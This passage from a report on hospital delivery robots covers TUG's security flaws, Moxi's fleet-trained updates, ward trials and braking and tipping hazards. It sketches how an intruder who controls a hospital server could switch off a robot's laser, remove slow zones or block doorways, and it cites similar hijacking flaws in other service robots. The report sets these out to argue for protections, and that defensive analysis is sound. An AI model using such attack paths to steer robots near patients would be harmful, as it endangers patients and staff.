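| Medicine drawers | Electronic locks on the cart | Fail, since Cynerio reported that commands could open them |

The most important unknown, in the third row, is whether TUG has a separate safety circuit that could override its software. The patent describes infrared sensors that detect objects within 18 inches (46 cm) of the bumper and send their readings to the operating software, which determines whether to stop or steer. Machine Design's *Robots making rounds* reports that TUG's infrared and ultrasonic sensors detect drip stands as well as people. Neither source describes a separate safety circuit.

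Aethon says that TUG also carries a SICK laser scanner but does not specify whether it is safety-rated. An intruder could switch off a laser on the robot. If that laser was a safety-rated scanner wired to the motors, switching it off would have stopped the robot, because the motors in such a circuit run only while the scanner sends an all-clear signal. If only the navigation software used the laser, the robot might have kept moving with one fewer way of detecting people.

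It is similarly unclear from Aethon's published material whether TUG keeps checking for obstacles under joystick control. Omron, which makes a comparable robot, requires performance level d for its emergency stop, personnel detection and speed limits in a published table. The same table lists a manual joystick bypass of personnel detection. A bypass is reasonable when an engineer is standing beside a robot stuck against a wall, because the scanner would otherwise prevent it from moving, but it would be dangerous if someone were controlling the robot remotely over a network.

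Aethon's specification sheet for the newer T3XL lists standards for risk assessment, electrical equipment and radio interference, but neither ISO 13849-1 nor IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control systems. The sheet also includes an encrypted link to Aethon's support centre, but that encryption would not have kept out an intruder who could already connect to the hospital's server.

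A hospital could find out in an afternoon whether a TUG driven by remote control would stop for a person. It could ask Aethon to drive one at a foam dummy in an empty corridor, then repeat the run with the navigation laser off.

Even a stop that passed this test would not protect everyone. At the blind corner described earlier, where a robot has to slow to about 0.48 m/s, an intruder could remove the slow zone and send a T3XL around the corner at its top speed of 0.76 m/s. The scanner would detect a person coming the other way and the brakes would work, but if the person kept walking, they would still collide. Safety hardware could limit the robot to 0.48 m/s everywhere, but journeys now made at top speed would then take about 58% longer.

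A stop also does not help when the intruder wants the robot to stand still and block a doorway. Staff then need to be able to push it aside quickly, even when it is fully loaded.

### Attackers in a safety assessment

Performance levels cover only random failures, which usually happen when nobody is in the robot's way. An intruder who can disable a protection can choose when to do it, and can watch through the robot's camera until a patient steps into the corridor. They can also disable it on every robot in the building at once, whereas random faults rarely affect two robots at the same time.

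An assessment that assumes the server has not been compromised therefore leaves out a class of accidents. Assessors cannot fix this by adding a failure rate for attacks, since nobody can calculate one from component tests. They can instead assume that an attacker already controls the server, then review each hazard again to identify what on the robot still limits it.

Protecting TUG robots against hijacking also protects people from honest mistakes. Aethon's vice-president said that when support staff change a route from Pittsburgh, "all the robots will know about it", and a wrong route would spread just as quickly. If the protection worked only against hijackers, a hospital might reasonably give it low priority, arguing that criminals usually want money, that nobody is known to have attacked a TUG, and that the loudest warnings came from a company selling the remedy. Brass himself told WITF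 that most attacks on hospitals are very simple, and Cynerio's research found that unchanged default passwords were the most common risk.

Separate safety hardware also makes security repairs easier. If the stopping function runs in the same software as everything else, each urgent patch could change how the robot stops, so the hospital must either retest stopping before using the robot or run it untested. If a separate circuit handles stopping, the maker can patch the rest of the robot without changing how it stops.

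### Security work since 2025

Researchers have since found similar mistakes in other service robots. The closest case involves Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company whose delivery robots work mainly in restaurants but also carry medicines in hospitals. An outsider could send the robots anywhere, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Hackable restaurant robots could serve sushi… at the attacker’s home* (2025). Pudu's system made no security checks after the initial login, so an attacker could also have disabled a whole fleet. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (2025), BobDaHacker, the researcher who found the flaws, complained that Pudu had no security contact and acted only after its customers heard about the problem. Fixing TUG's flaws had depended on Aethon responding to CISA.

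A security flaw in a cloud service can expose many more robots than one in a hospital's own server. TUG's servers belonged to individual hospitals, so an intruder had to get into each one separately. Yarbo, which makes garden robots, connected all of its machines to a single service. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that anyone with one valid set of login details could send commands to any Yarbo robot. The service needed to check which robots each user was allowed to command. Removing the robots' shared password would not have been enough, because any customer's stolen login would have worked equally well.

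The security company IOActive (2026) tested three consumer robots and found that none had the basic protections it had recommended in 2017, such as encryption and authentication. An attacker could turn off the suction motors of a window-cleaning robot while it was working. As with TUG's laser, a remote command could disable something the machine needed to operate safely.

Better logins would prevent many of these attacks, but not all. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of security in robots and other physical AI systems, describes correctly formatted commands that are unsafe because of the machine's state or the timing. An order to drive at 0.76 m/s is ordinary for a TUG in an empty service corridor but dangerous at a blind corner. If an attacker sends that order using a nurse's stolen password, the server's login check will not stop it. The robot itself has to check the order against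 its speed and surroundings, using sensors and limits that the server cannot change.

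## Moxi, a hospital robot with an arm that learns from its fleet

Moxi is a delivery robot with an arm, which it uses to open doors and press lift buttons. Its maker, Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas, collects data from the Moxis working in hospitals, uses it to train new software and sends that software to the fleet. A hospital's robots may therefore behave differently after an update, even if the hospital tested them thoroughly beforehand.

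### The robot and its errands

Moxi has a wheeled base and a humanoid upper body with a head, according to *HoLLiE C* (2023), a paper on another care robot. Its arm has seven joints and a two-finger gripper, and its sensors include a laser scanner and a camera. Moxi is four feet (1.2 m) tall and weighs 300 pounds (136 kg), according to the American Hospital Association's *Collaborative Robot Aims to Ease Stress on Nurses*. It can carry up to 70 pounds (32 kg), which brings its maximum loaded weight to 370 pounds (168 kg).

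Moxis deliver medicines, laboratory samples, and light equipment and supplies, according to the 2025 annual report of Serve Robotics, which makes pavement delivery robots and bought Diligent in January 2026. The hospital group ChristianaCare planned to link its five Moxis to patients' electronic records so that the robots could predict when nurses would need something. Such software affects where and when a robot goes, but not necessarily how it drives near people.

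Moxi uses its arm and the hospital's badge readers to get through doors and call lifts. Unlike TUG, it doesn't need a link to the building's systems, so the hospital doesn't have to alter the building. But because Moxi calls a lift by pressing the button, it has to take whichever car arrives, even if people are in it. The arm is also a hazard because it reaches up to button height, where a laser scanner mounted near the floor would not detect a person leaning across to press the same button. Limits on the arm's speed and force would make contact less harmful, but Diligent Robotics (2026) gives no figures for either in its announcement of the latest model, Moxi 2.0.

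According to *3D Recognition Based on Sensor Modalities for Robotic Systems*, a survey of robot sensing, hospitals give Moxi jobs that need no interaction with patients, such as taking supplies to their rooms and removing bags of linen. Moxis still enter patient care areas, and the American Hospital Association's article shows a patient taking a selfie beside one. None of these sources gives a minimum distance from patients or names an area the robot may not enter.

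Staff may not be able to tell a Moxi to get out of the way. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) reports that the robot cannot understand spoken instructions, but a later review, *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, says it has speech recognition. A hospital can test this on its own robot, preferably before staff need to give it a spoken instruction in an emergency.

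### When people help it remotely

Diligent Robotics says Moxi 2.0 can resolve more situations by itself, which implies that people still have to resolve others. The company does not say when remote staff step in, how many robots each person watches, or whether these staff can drive the robot or move its arm.

Serve gives more detail about its own pavement robots, which remote supervisors help at road crossings and in places the robots cannot navigate. If a supervisor accidentally puts a robot at risk of a collision, the robot is designed to override the command and stop. A similar protection would have addressed the main worry about hijacked TUGs, provided an intruder could not switch it off. The annual report attributes this feature to "our robots" and elsewhere lists medical equipment among the obstacles they avoid, so the passage may cover Moxi, although it doesn't mention Moxi by name.

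### The fleet and its new owner

Serve agreed to pay $29 million for Diligent, plus up to $5.3 million if the business met certain targets (Wessling, 2026, *Serve Robotics to acquire hospital logistics provider Diligent Robotics*). Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said the fleet had about 100 robots. Published figures from before and after the sale are not very consistent. The table includes two from the press, GamesBeat's *Diligent Robotics unveils Moxi 2.0 mobile robots for workplaces* and Open Magazine's *Renting Robots Is the Future*.

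| Date | Source | Robots | Hospitals | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GamesBeat | not given | over 25 | over 1.25 million |
| January 2026 | Wessling | about 100 | over 25 | over 1.25 million |
| March 2026 | *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics* | not given | over 30 | over 500,000 |
| July 2026 | Open Magazine | about 100 | not given | not given |
| August 2026 | Diligent Robotics | not given | over 25 | over 40,000 at one hospital |

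The March review probably used an old delivery count, though that would not explain its higher number of hospitals. In October 2025 Diligent expected to double the number of hospitals it serves every year and have thousands of robots at work by 2030. Ten months later it still gave the number of hospitals as over 25. Diligent also wants to put 15 or more robots in a single hospital, up from an average of about four now, so Moxis would meet each other in corridors much more often.

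Diligent's robots made 1.25 million deliveries in three years. If 100 robots had worked throughout that time, each would have averaged about 11 deliveries a day. The fleet was probably smaller at first, so the true average is probably higher. The TUG fleets compared earlier made roughly 10 to 34 deliveries per robot per day.

Hospitals rent their Moxis, according to Open Magazine, so they depend on Serve Robotics for repairs and updates. Serve lost $49 million on revenue of $3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). It then had about $197 million in cash and securities, enough to cover a little over a year of operating spending at that quarter's rate without raising more. A hospital might reasonably ask who would issue safety fixes if Serve stopped supporting the robot.

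### What Moxi 2.0 learns

Diligent showed the design of Moxi 2.0 in October 2025 and began sending the robot to hospitals in August 2026. The company says it has ten times the computing power of the old one, perceives its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster, and has better cameras and other sensors. Some of the claimed improvements are hard to check. For example, Diligent promises longer operating hours, up to 18 a day, but the American Hospital Association had already said that the earlier Moxi worked 22-hour shifts.

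The more important change is what Diligent calls a World Model. In AI research, a world model is usually a model trained to predict what will happen next, including the effects of the robot's own actions. In a corridor, it might predict that a porter pushing a bed is about to turn left, so that the robot can move aside early. Diligent says its version should improve navigation, task completion and adaptation over time. The company developed the Moxi 2.0 platform partly in simulation and partly with an Nvidia tool that compresses 3D laser scans into a form a model can process.

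Diligent has not explained how much control the World Model has. It might only suggest routes, or predict people's movements for a conventional planner to use, or it might drive the wheels itself. The company said in 2025 that it was developing an "end-to-end action model" for crowded spaces and for handling objects. In such a model, a single trained network turns sensor readings into movements, with no separate planner for an engineer to inspect. Diligent does not say in its 2026 announcement whether this is the World Model, or whether a robot remembers one encounter in a way that affects the next. A Moxi's behaviour might therefore depend on its past encounters even between updates.

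### How updates reach robots in service

According to Diligent Robotics, Moxis record what happens on their rounds, and the company uses these recordings to train the World Model on Amazon's cloud computers. Hospitals then receive the improved version in a software update. In October 2025, Diligent expected its data to grow to petabytes (millions of gigabytes) within a year, Robotics and Automation News reported. Its chief operating officer has promoted renting as a way for hospitals to always have the latest software.

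So learned updates reach robots in service. Diligent describes the improvement as continual, but a hospital would receive it in steps, one with each new version. An event in one hospital could also change how a Moxi drives in another hospital that has never had a similar event.

Serve wants to share learning even more widely. *Welcoming Diligent Robotics*, by its chief executive, Kashani, sets out the goal of a single driving system and a single pool of data for pavements and hospitals. A bigger pool would contain more of the rare events that a robot most needs to learn about. But Serve's newest pavement robots can travel at up to 11 mph (18 km/h), among pedestrians who can mostly step aside. Behaviour learned there could be wrong for a ward, and someone would have to check for it.

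Diligent does not say in its announcement who approves an update, what tests it must pass, whether it goes to a few robots first, or whether a hospital can refuse it. Serve Robotics warns investors that hospitals may restrict or suspend Moxi's use. That gives a hospital some leverage, but only if it knows that an update has arrived and what has changed.

The training objective also matters, and Diligent has not published it. An update can improve average performance while making a rare case worse. For example, if the training mainly rewards quick deliveries, the model might learn to hesitate less in crowds and, as a side effect, pass closer to a patient with a drip stand. A hospital that looked only at delivery times would see an improvement and miss the added risk.

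### Moving with more confidence

Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, said the first Moxi "often had to move conservatively" to operate safely around fast-moving people, doors and carts. Thomaz said the new one can move "with more confidence without compromising safety". The company gives no top speed, passing distance or rate of protective stops for either model, so outsiders cannot tell how much less cautious the new one is.

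Some extra confidence could be justified, because a robot that hesitates in a doorway is also a hazard, and nurses at the MultiCare hospitals complained that their Moxis got in the way. A robot that recognises a wheelchair early can also steer gently around it instead of braking at the last moment.

Faster perception by itself justifies only a modest increase in speed, because it does not shorten the braking and the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. In the earlier stopping example, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 s needed a gap of 2.88 m to stop for someone walking towards it. If perception accounted for 0.2 s of that reaction time and a faster computer cut it to 0.02 s, the gap would shrink to 2.41 m. If the robot kept the old gap and drove faster instead, it could reach about 1.17 m/s.

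Even this gain depends on the new computer triggering the stop. If a separate safety-rated scanner triggers it instead, the reaction is no faster than before. The robot would then have to keep its old limits wherever it relied on that scanner, however well it interpreted camera images of the corridor.

### The part that should stay fixed

A robot that learns can still be safe if a simpler layer, which the training cannot change, stops it in time. The relevant disclosure from Diligent Robotics is that "all safety and autonomy behaviors run onboard", so a Moxi that loses its Wi-Fi connection should still be able to stop for a person. But this does not establish that the stopping function is separate from the learned software, or that updates do not change it.

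The announcement gives no performance level for any safety function and does not mention a safety-rated scanner. GamesBeat reported in 2025 that Moxi 2.0 would run on Nvidia's Thor computer. It also called Diligent an early adopter of IGX Thor, an industrial version with functional safety features, which are meant to keep a machine safe when a part fails. The 2026 announcement lists "NVIDIA-powered A2000 compute", so the delivered robot may not have IGX Thor's safety features.

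Changing the mobile base raises a similar problem. Diligent built the first Moxi on a base from Fetch Robotics. Fetch's owner, Zebra Technologies, decided in 2025 to wind down its mobile robot business and sold its robotics division the following April. The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026) describes Fetch's customers as left in limbo. Diligent told the publication that Moxi 2.0 can keep the Fetch base or move to another. The base contains the motors and brakes, and may also contain the scanner that triggers a stop. If Diligent changed the base, someone would have to measure the stopping distances again and reassess the safety functions, even if the software stayed the same.

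Serve Robotics told investors in its annual report that it had not experienced any material safety incidents. It had owned Diligent for only a short time, so the statement may not cover Moxi's earlier years. A company could also reasonably decide that a minor injury, such as a bruised ankle, is not "material."

### Evidence on time saved and reliability

Diligent published the most specific customer figures, which come from Children's Hospital Los Angeles. The hospital's Moxis have completed more than 40,000 deliveries, which an executive there equated to over 16,000 hours of staff time, or about 24 minutes per delivery. That seems long for one errand on foot, unless it involves a distant pharmacy and a slow lift, and the hospital does not explain how it calculated the total. If staff would have needed only ten minutes per delivery, the robots would have saved about 6,700 hours, minus the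 time staff spent loading, unloading and rescuing them.

*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* repeats a broader claim that Moxi saves staff up to 30% of their time. Independent research makes it hard to believe that nurses save that much. *Nurses' attitudes toward the use of robots in healthcare* (Yamanaka, Kajiwara and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey which found that nurses spend about 10% of their time on tasks that other people could do. That is 72 minutes of a 12-hour shift, while 30% would be more than three and a half hours. The higher estimates of non-nursing work, at 30 to 40%, may include jobs that a delivery robot cannot take over.

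*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) also found a modest benefit in a simulation of other delivery robots. The robots gave staff 143 to 234 more minutes of unbroken free time per 100 beds per day, depending on the building's layout. The higher figure is about half of one person's eight-hour shift.

Diligent's announcement does not give the share of errands that a Moxi finishes without help. The nearest comparison is a research robot that also had an arm and used doors and lifts. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes long-term tests of this robot by Schulze and colleagues in a care home for older people and a university office building. The robot succeeded in 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80.0% of 40 at the other. A commercial robot with years of practice may do much better, but its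 delivery total would not show this because it leaves out failures.

Reviewers have found little independent evidence about robots of this type. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* notes that researchers have tested few hospital assistance robots in the field for long periods. In *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics*, Mukherjee, Lambert and colleagues (2026) advise laboratories to treat reported gains from mobile robots with caution, because much of the evidence comes from pilots and from the robots' sellers. Yet they also present Moxi's 1.25 million deliveries as proof that it works effectively, and some of them work for a robotics company. Serve Robotics acknowledges in the risk section of its annual report that long-term trials have not substantiated its core products' benefits. Lawyers write such sections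 to be pessimistic, but this statement is consistent with the reviewers' findings.

### Staff opinion and the nursing shortage

Nurses are generally receptive to robots that would lighten their work, according to *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, but researchers understand much less about what goes wrong when the robots arrive. MultiCare, for example, had 14 Moxis before it suspended them. It had first tried four for three months at its Deaconess hospital in Spokane. The American Hospital Association's *Telling the Hospital Story* described their cartoonish noises and eyes that turned into hearts when they met people. But at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, use of the robots is still growing, and the hospital has added a third. The praise from its nursing leaders and pharmacy team comes through an executive quoted in Diligent's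 own announcement, so it is weaker evidence than a survey of the nurses who unload the drawers.

Critics doubt that Moxi can do much about the shortage of nurses. The American Hospital Association cites a Nurse.org report that argued the robot has too few uses in nursing to make a real difference and suggested that hospitals consider whether hiring nurses would be a better investment. ChristianaCare bought its five Moxis with a $1.5 million grant, or $300,000 per robot, though the grant may also have covered other costs. The robots were to serve 11 units with more than 400 nurses, or about 80 nurses per robot.

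A rough calculation supports the critics. A Moxi that made 20 deliveries a day and saved 24 minutes on each would free eight hours, or one person's working day. If it saved ten minutes on each, it would free a little over three hours. That time would also be spread in small pieces over many people, some of them porters or pharmacy technicians. A nurse spared one trip to the pharmacy could spend ten more minutes with a patient, which is worthwhile but would not make up for a nurse missing from the shift.

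## Ward trials in which nurses tested robots

Most published figures on TUG and Moxi come from their makers or from hospitals that use them. Researchers have also run trials of other robots and asked nurses and patients for their opinions. Two of these trials took place in working hospitals, one in Singapore and one in Estonia. The researchers learned a good deal about whether people liked the robots but collected very little data on whether the robots were likely to hurt anyone.

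### Florence on a Singapore ward

*An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of Florence, a humanoid robot, on a general medicine ward at Singapore's Alexandra Hospital between October 2021 and July 2022. Florence drives to a patient's bed and identifies the patient by face. In the trial, it measured vital signs, such as blood pressure, and delivered medicines and refreshments.

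Research assistants sent the robot, Florence, to 67 patients, each of whom tried it once under supervision. They analysed 390 videos, noting what the patients said and did. Of the 53 patients who completed a survey, 87% considered the robot safe to use in their care and 72% thought it was not prone to accidents. Eleven nurses discussed the robot in focus groups.

The nurses had more doubts. Some tested whether Florence might cause an accident, and one stood in front of it. The nurse said "suddenly it braked and toppled a bit", presumably meaning that it tilted without falling over. The nurse worried about what would happen if it braked like that when staff were rushing out of a cubicle (a bay with several beds) to fetch something.

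This improvised test produced the trial's most useful evidence about collisions, but Lim and colleagues report no measurements from it, such as Florence's speed, how hard it braked, how far it tilted or how often it stopped suddenly.

Another nurse said Florence stopped so far from the bed that a patient might fall while reaching for it. The videos support this concern. In 60% of cases the patient's finger did not fit properly into the sensor, either because of how they placed it or because they had difficulty leaning forward. Some visibly strained to reach the sensor, although the researchers had recruited only people without physical or cognitive impairments. Keeping a robot well away from a bed makes a collision less likely but means a frail patient has to reach further.

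One nurse manager suggested keeping Florence in a single cubicle with younger, English-speaking patients who could walk. That would make navigation easier and falls less likely, but these patients need the least help. Another nurse estimated that 80% of people need help taking their medicine. Florence could deliver the medicine but could not help patients swallow it.

### Why a sudden stop can be dangerous

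A protective stop protects the person in front of the robot, but it can endanger people behind and tip the robot or its load.

When the wheels brake, the upper part of the robot tends to keep moving, which can lift the rear wheels off the floor. Let h be the height of the robot's centre of mass, b the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The rear wheels begin to lift when the braking deceleration exceeds

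a = g·b/h

If a tall robot has h = 0.7 m and b = 0.2 m, its rear wheels would lift under braking at 2.8 m/s², almost three times the braking rate in the earlier stopping examples. If staff loaded a high shelf and raised the centre of mass to 0.9 m, the wheels would lift at 2.2 m/s².

A robot that tilts may still drop back onto its wheels. For it to tip over completely, its centre of mass must rise by √(h² + b²) − h, which is 2.8 cm for the unloaded robot. The energy for this comes from the robot's motion, and on a level floor a robot moving at less than about 0.74 m/s does not have enough, however hard it brakes. With the loaded shelf, that limit falls to about 0.66 m/s. Florence's designers had programmed it to move slowly, so the tilt that alarmed the nurse may have been harmless. A faster robot could fall, and so could a slow one on a ramp or with a patient leaning on it. An open drink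 or a loose tray of samples could also spill without the robot tilting.

Hard braking also leaves less room for anyone walking behind. A robot moving at 1.0 m/s travels 0.50 m after its brakes engage if it slows at 1.0 m/s², but only 0.17 m if it slows at 3.0 m/s². If a nurse following at the same speed walks another metre before stopping, the nurse must be at least 0.50 m behind the robot to avoid a collision under the gentler braking, and 0.83 m behind under the harder braking. The harder braking therefore gives a person in front 0.33 m more room but requires the nurse to follow that much farther back. A porter pushing a heavy bed would need even more room.

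A stopped robot can also be a hazard. In some of Sorokoletova and Iocchi's simulations of the intensive-care emergency described earlier, the robot could not find a safe place to wait, so it stopped where it was and one or more of the running staff collided with it. Its planner predicted the paths of only the two nearest moving people, which was too few for a crowd.

Designers can reduce these risks by making the robot brake earlier and more gently, but it then needs a longer protective field. At 1.0 m/s, halving the braking rate from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s² increases the stopping distance from 0.80 to 1.30 m. On a cluttered ward, more people and trolleys would then trigger a stop. Driving more slowly helps people in front of the robot and behind it, but deliveries take longer. One in five of Florence's patients already wanted it to move faster.

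A hospital could test for tipping before a robot reaches the ward. Staff could put the heaviest permitted load on its highest shelf, trigger a stop at top speed, and film the wheels from the side.

### One robot and a mixed fleet in Tartu

In the second trial, a robot carried blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (Valner, Masnavi and colleagues, 2022) describes software that coordinates robots of different makes, as well as doors and lifts. But only one robot, a TIAGo from PAL Robotics, worked in the hospital. A Clearpath Jackal joined it only in a test environment.

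A staff member put the samples in the robot's bin and confirmed this on a touchscreen. The robot then passed through two doors and along a narrow, busy hallway, keeping to the right. At the laboratory, someone had to come out and unload it before it could return.

Valner and colleagues report successful deliveries and provide a video of one complete run. They do not give the number of runs, the success rate, or how often people had to intervene or navigation failed. The trial therefore shows that such a delivery is possible on this route, but not that it is reliable.

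Lio, a care robot with an arm, completed 85.5% of its daily deliveries between February and May 2020, according to *Lio* (2020). *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings* reports that the care-home robot mentioned earlier got through doors in 94.8% of 115 attempts and used lifts successfully in 93.2% of 44. A robot that succeeded at 94.8% of doors would fail on about one in ten trips through two doors, and each failure could leave it standing in somebody's way.

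The Tartu trial is more useful for its account of what can go wrong. False obstacles on the map, such as one in the middle of a hallway, can make a robot behave oddly, so the researchers advise checking maps by hand. The robot should ideally wait somewhere safe until a crowded hallway clears, but the software did not support this.

Staff also need to be able to stop the robot and move it aside in an emergency. Valner and colleagues note that this becomes harder as a robot gains equipment and weight. They still planned to switch to a robot with an arm, so that laboratory staff would not have to come out to unload it.

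Two doors enclosed a space between intensive care and the hallway. The team opened one for the robot with a small motor that swiped a key card, and the other with a motor that waved a sheet of plastic at a sensor. These devices ran out of power, and the exposed card was a security risk. A robot stuck between the doors could also have obstructed staff on their way to a patient.

### Acceptance before and after a demonstration

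Three recent studies asked people whether they would accept a robot, but their results are hard to compare because the participants had experienced different things.

*Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* (Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert, 2026) describes a trial in which 30 people tested a robot in a simulated ward at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Most were nurses or nursing assistants, and a few had moved into related jobs. They worked in pairs, taking turns as nurse and patient, while the robot passed on messages, delivered items and brought drinks. Some of those playing patients used a walking frame or a wheelchair. Each session lasted about 90 minutes, including training.

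The median score was 20 out of 21 for ease of use and 224.5 out of 300 for intention to use the robot, although individual intention scores ranged from 0 to 300. The robot weighed 133 kg, but its top speed was only 1.4 km/h (0.39 m/s). With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier, it would stop within about 0.19 m. The participants' scores might not apply to a robot moving two or three times as fast.

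For *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, Tan, Chan and Taye (2026) interviewed 16 nurses at a Singapore hospital that had held small pilots and demonstrations of robots but did not use them routinely. The nurses hoped that robots would lift heavy patients and fetch water, but worried that the robots would malfunction and that staff would rely on them too much. One wanted nurses to know how to override a robot and take over. Another asked, "Will it be a helping hand or extra workload for us?" All 16 were women aged 21 to 32, so older nurses may have different concerns.

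The most reassuring safety figure comes from *Acceptance of a robotic system for nursing care* (Madi, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 nurses, care recipients and relatives in Germany. Of these, 84% did not consider the prototype a threat to care recipients' safety, though the paper's results section gives the figure as 86%. The prototype was an arm that lifts and holds a bedridden patient's limbs while a nurse works, so the figure is little evidence about the safety of a robot driving down a corridor. None of the participants had used the arm. The nurses watched a live demonstration, and the others watched a video in which a healthy person played the patient.

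### How opinions can change with longer use

People who volunteer to try a robot may already like technology, as Friese and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers are also there during a demonstration to explain the robot and deal with faults, which nurses have to do themselves on an ordinary shift, along with loading and unloading. Mutlu and Forlizzi's study of TUG showed how much resentment this extra work can cause on a busy ward.

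A short trial is also unlikely to include rare events. Suppose a robot makes one dangerous sudden stop in every 100 hours of operation. Friese and colleagues' 15 sessions lasted about 22.5 hours in total. Even if the robot had been running throughout, there would be about an 80% chance that no participant saw such a stop.

A two-month trial at El Carme, a care centre in Spain, allowed more time for rare problems to appear. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* describes how a TIAGo, the model used in Tartu, patrolled patients' rooms and alerted staff if someone had fallen. The robot completed 641 rounds in 327.8 hours and covered 78.2 km. Over that many hours, there would be about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the dangerous stops in the example.

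Longer use at El Carme exposed technical problems that laboratory tests had missed. Before the two-month trial, the developers found that long patrols could cause internal failures, such as camera images arriving too slowly, so they added a way for the robot to recover by itself. If the robot became completely lost, someone had to drive it back to its charging station. During the trial, use of the robot dipped when new patients and staff arrived. A first-day survey would not have detected this, because the people who later stopped using the robot might not yet have worked there.

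Real wards are also less orderly than simulated ones. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* draws on 53 hours of observation in an American hospital. The researchers saw a full rubbish bag left in a doorway, and a patient who set off for the toilet with a walking frame but asked for a wheelchair halfway there. A robot planning to pass that patient would have had to wait or find another route.

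A high score after 90 minutes is weak evidence of how staff will feel after six months, though their opinions won't necessarily get worse. Nurses might grow less anxious as they learn when a robot will stop, and one nurse whom Tan and colleagues interviewed wanted time to find out how reliable the robot was.

### Perceived and measured safety

Perceived safety is how safe people judge a robot to be. Measured safety comes from recording what the robot does, such as its stopping distance and how often it touches someone in a known number of hours. The table compares the two in studies with some evidence of both.

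| Study | What people thought | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | 87% of patients considered Florence safe | Some patients strained to reach it, and it tilted when a nurse made it brake |
| Sorokoletova and Iocchi | Physicians gave the robot's behaviour an average score of 82% | It succeeded in half of the simulated emergency runs |

In the clearest example of ratings that fail to reflect a problem, Sorokoletova and Iocchi showed 40 hospital physicians ten videos of a simulated robot and asked them to rate its behaviour from 1 to 5. Average acceptability was 81.5% in medical situations and 81.9% in others. Yet the robot succeeded in all its runs in a wide, clear corridor and in only half of its emergency runs. The ratings would not have helped a hospital identify the more dangerous situation.

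One reason may be that a video shows a single run, so a physician who watched the robot avoid a crowd could reasonably approve of that run without knowing that the robot failed in others. But the measured success rate is also imprecise. The robot succeeded in five of the ten emergency runs, and if those runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 19% to 81%.

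People can also collide with a robot without feeling unsafe. Haba, Miyashita and colleagues (2026), in *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities*, asked staff in Japan about a small companion robot that moves on its own. In a short-stay unit, the median scores were 3 out of 5 for collisions with the robot and 2 for feeling unsafe. Nobody reported an injury or other harm caused by the robot. It weighed 4.2 kg, so most collisions were probably trivial. The robot in the Berlin study weighs about 32 times as much, and staff who were equally relaxed about bumping into it could get hurt.

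Conversely, people may feel unsafe around a robot that poses little danger. Florence's tilt frightened the nurse, even though braking alone may not be able to tip over a slow robot. The fear could still affect safety if it led nurses to jump out of the robot's way while carrying something.

A good safety record from a small trial can also mislead. *Effectiveness of mobile robots collecting vital signs and radiation dose rate* reports a randomised trial with patients receiving radioactive iodine. Researchers recorded 12 adverse events and attributed none to the robot. The reported rate of 16.67% implies 72 patients. Even if all of them encountered the robot, the trial could only rule out a risk of robot-related harm above about 4% per patient, with 95% confidence. A risk just below that would still be far too high for a hospital with thousands of patients.

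People may feel uncomfortable around a robot even if it never collides with anyone. Staff might avoid collisions by pressing themselves against the wall whenever it passes. To detect this, a trial would need to record how people move as well as how often the robot touches them, and ask them how they felt.

### What patients have said

Patients have generally been more positive than nurses. None of the patients who met Florence showed obvious fear, although six hesitated. They rated their comfort with it at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and some thanked it. Their concerns were mostly about their own care, such as that Florence might give them the wrong medicine or mistake them for someone else. Half reported long waits caused by navigation errors or failed face recognition, and only half trusted it to work without a nurse stepping in.

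Lim and colleagues also found that patients tended to blame themselves when they had trouble using the robot, for instance by citing their unfamiliarity with it. A survey could therefore miss design faults. A patient who nearly falls while reaching for a sensor may blame their own clumsiness and still report that the robot was safe.

In the German survey, none of the 20 care recipients thought the robotic arm would frighten or injure them. The nurses were less sure, partly because they were thinking of patients with dementia, whom Madi and colleagues had not included. The two groups may also have disagreed partly because the care recipients had seen only a video of the arm, while the nurses had watched it move in front of them.

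Patients and nurses also meet a robot in different places. Florence's patients mostly judged it from their beds, as it slowly approached to do something for them, while nurses had to imagine meeting it as they left a cubicle with their hands full. The patients' 87% is therefore a poor guide to how safe the robot is in a corridor, even for patients walking there.

Patients' views of being watched are less well documented. Lim and colleagues mention patients in Los Angeles who feared that Moxi's eyes might be a form of surveillance, but they cite a study of a different robot.

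This research largely leaves out the patients a robot is most likely to injure. Only 12 of the 53 people who answered the Florence survey were 60 or older, although nurses said older people are the main group on such wards. Patients with dementia or delirium may be unable to consent to a trial or complete a 75-question survey, but they may still walk in front of a robot. With suitable ethical approval, researchers could learn more by analysing video of how these patients move around a robot, as they did with Florence's patients.

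## A delivery-robot injury and the gaps in incident records

Ward trials are too short and too small to show how often robots hurt people. Injury records could, but the existing ones are poor. In one of the better-documented delivery-robot injuries, a food-delivery robot on a university campus reversed into a parking attendant and knocked her over in September 2023. The public learned of it a year later, and it is still unclear why the robot reversed.

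### The collision at Arizona State University

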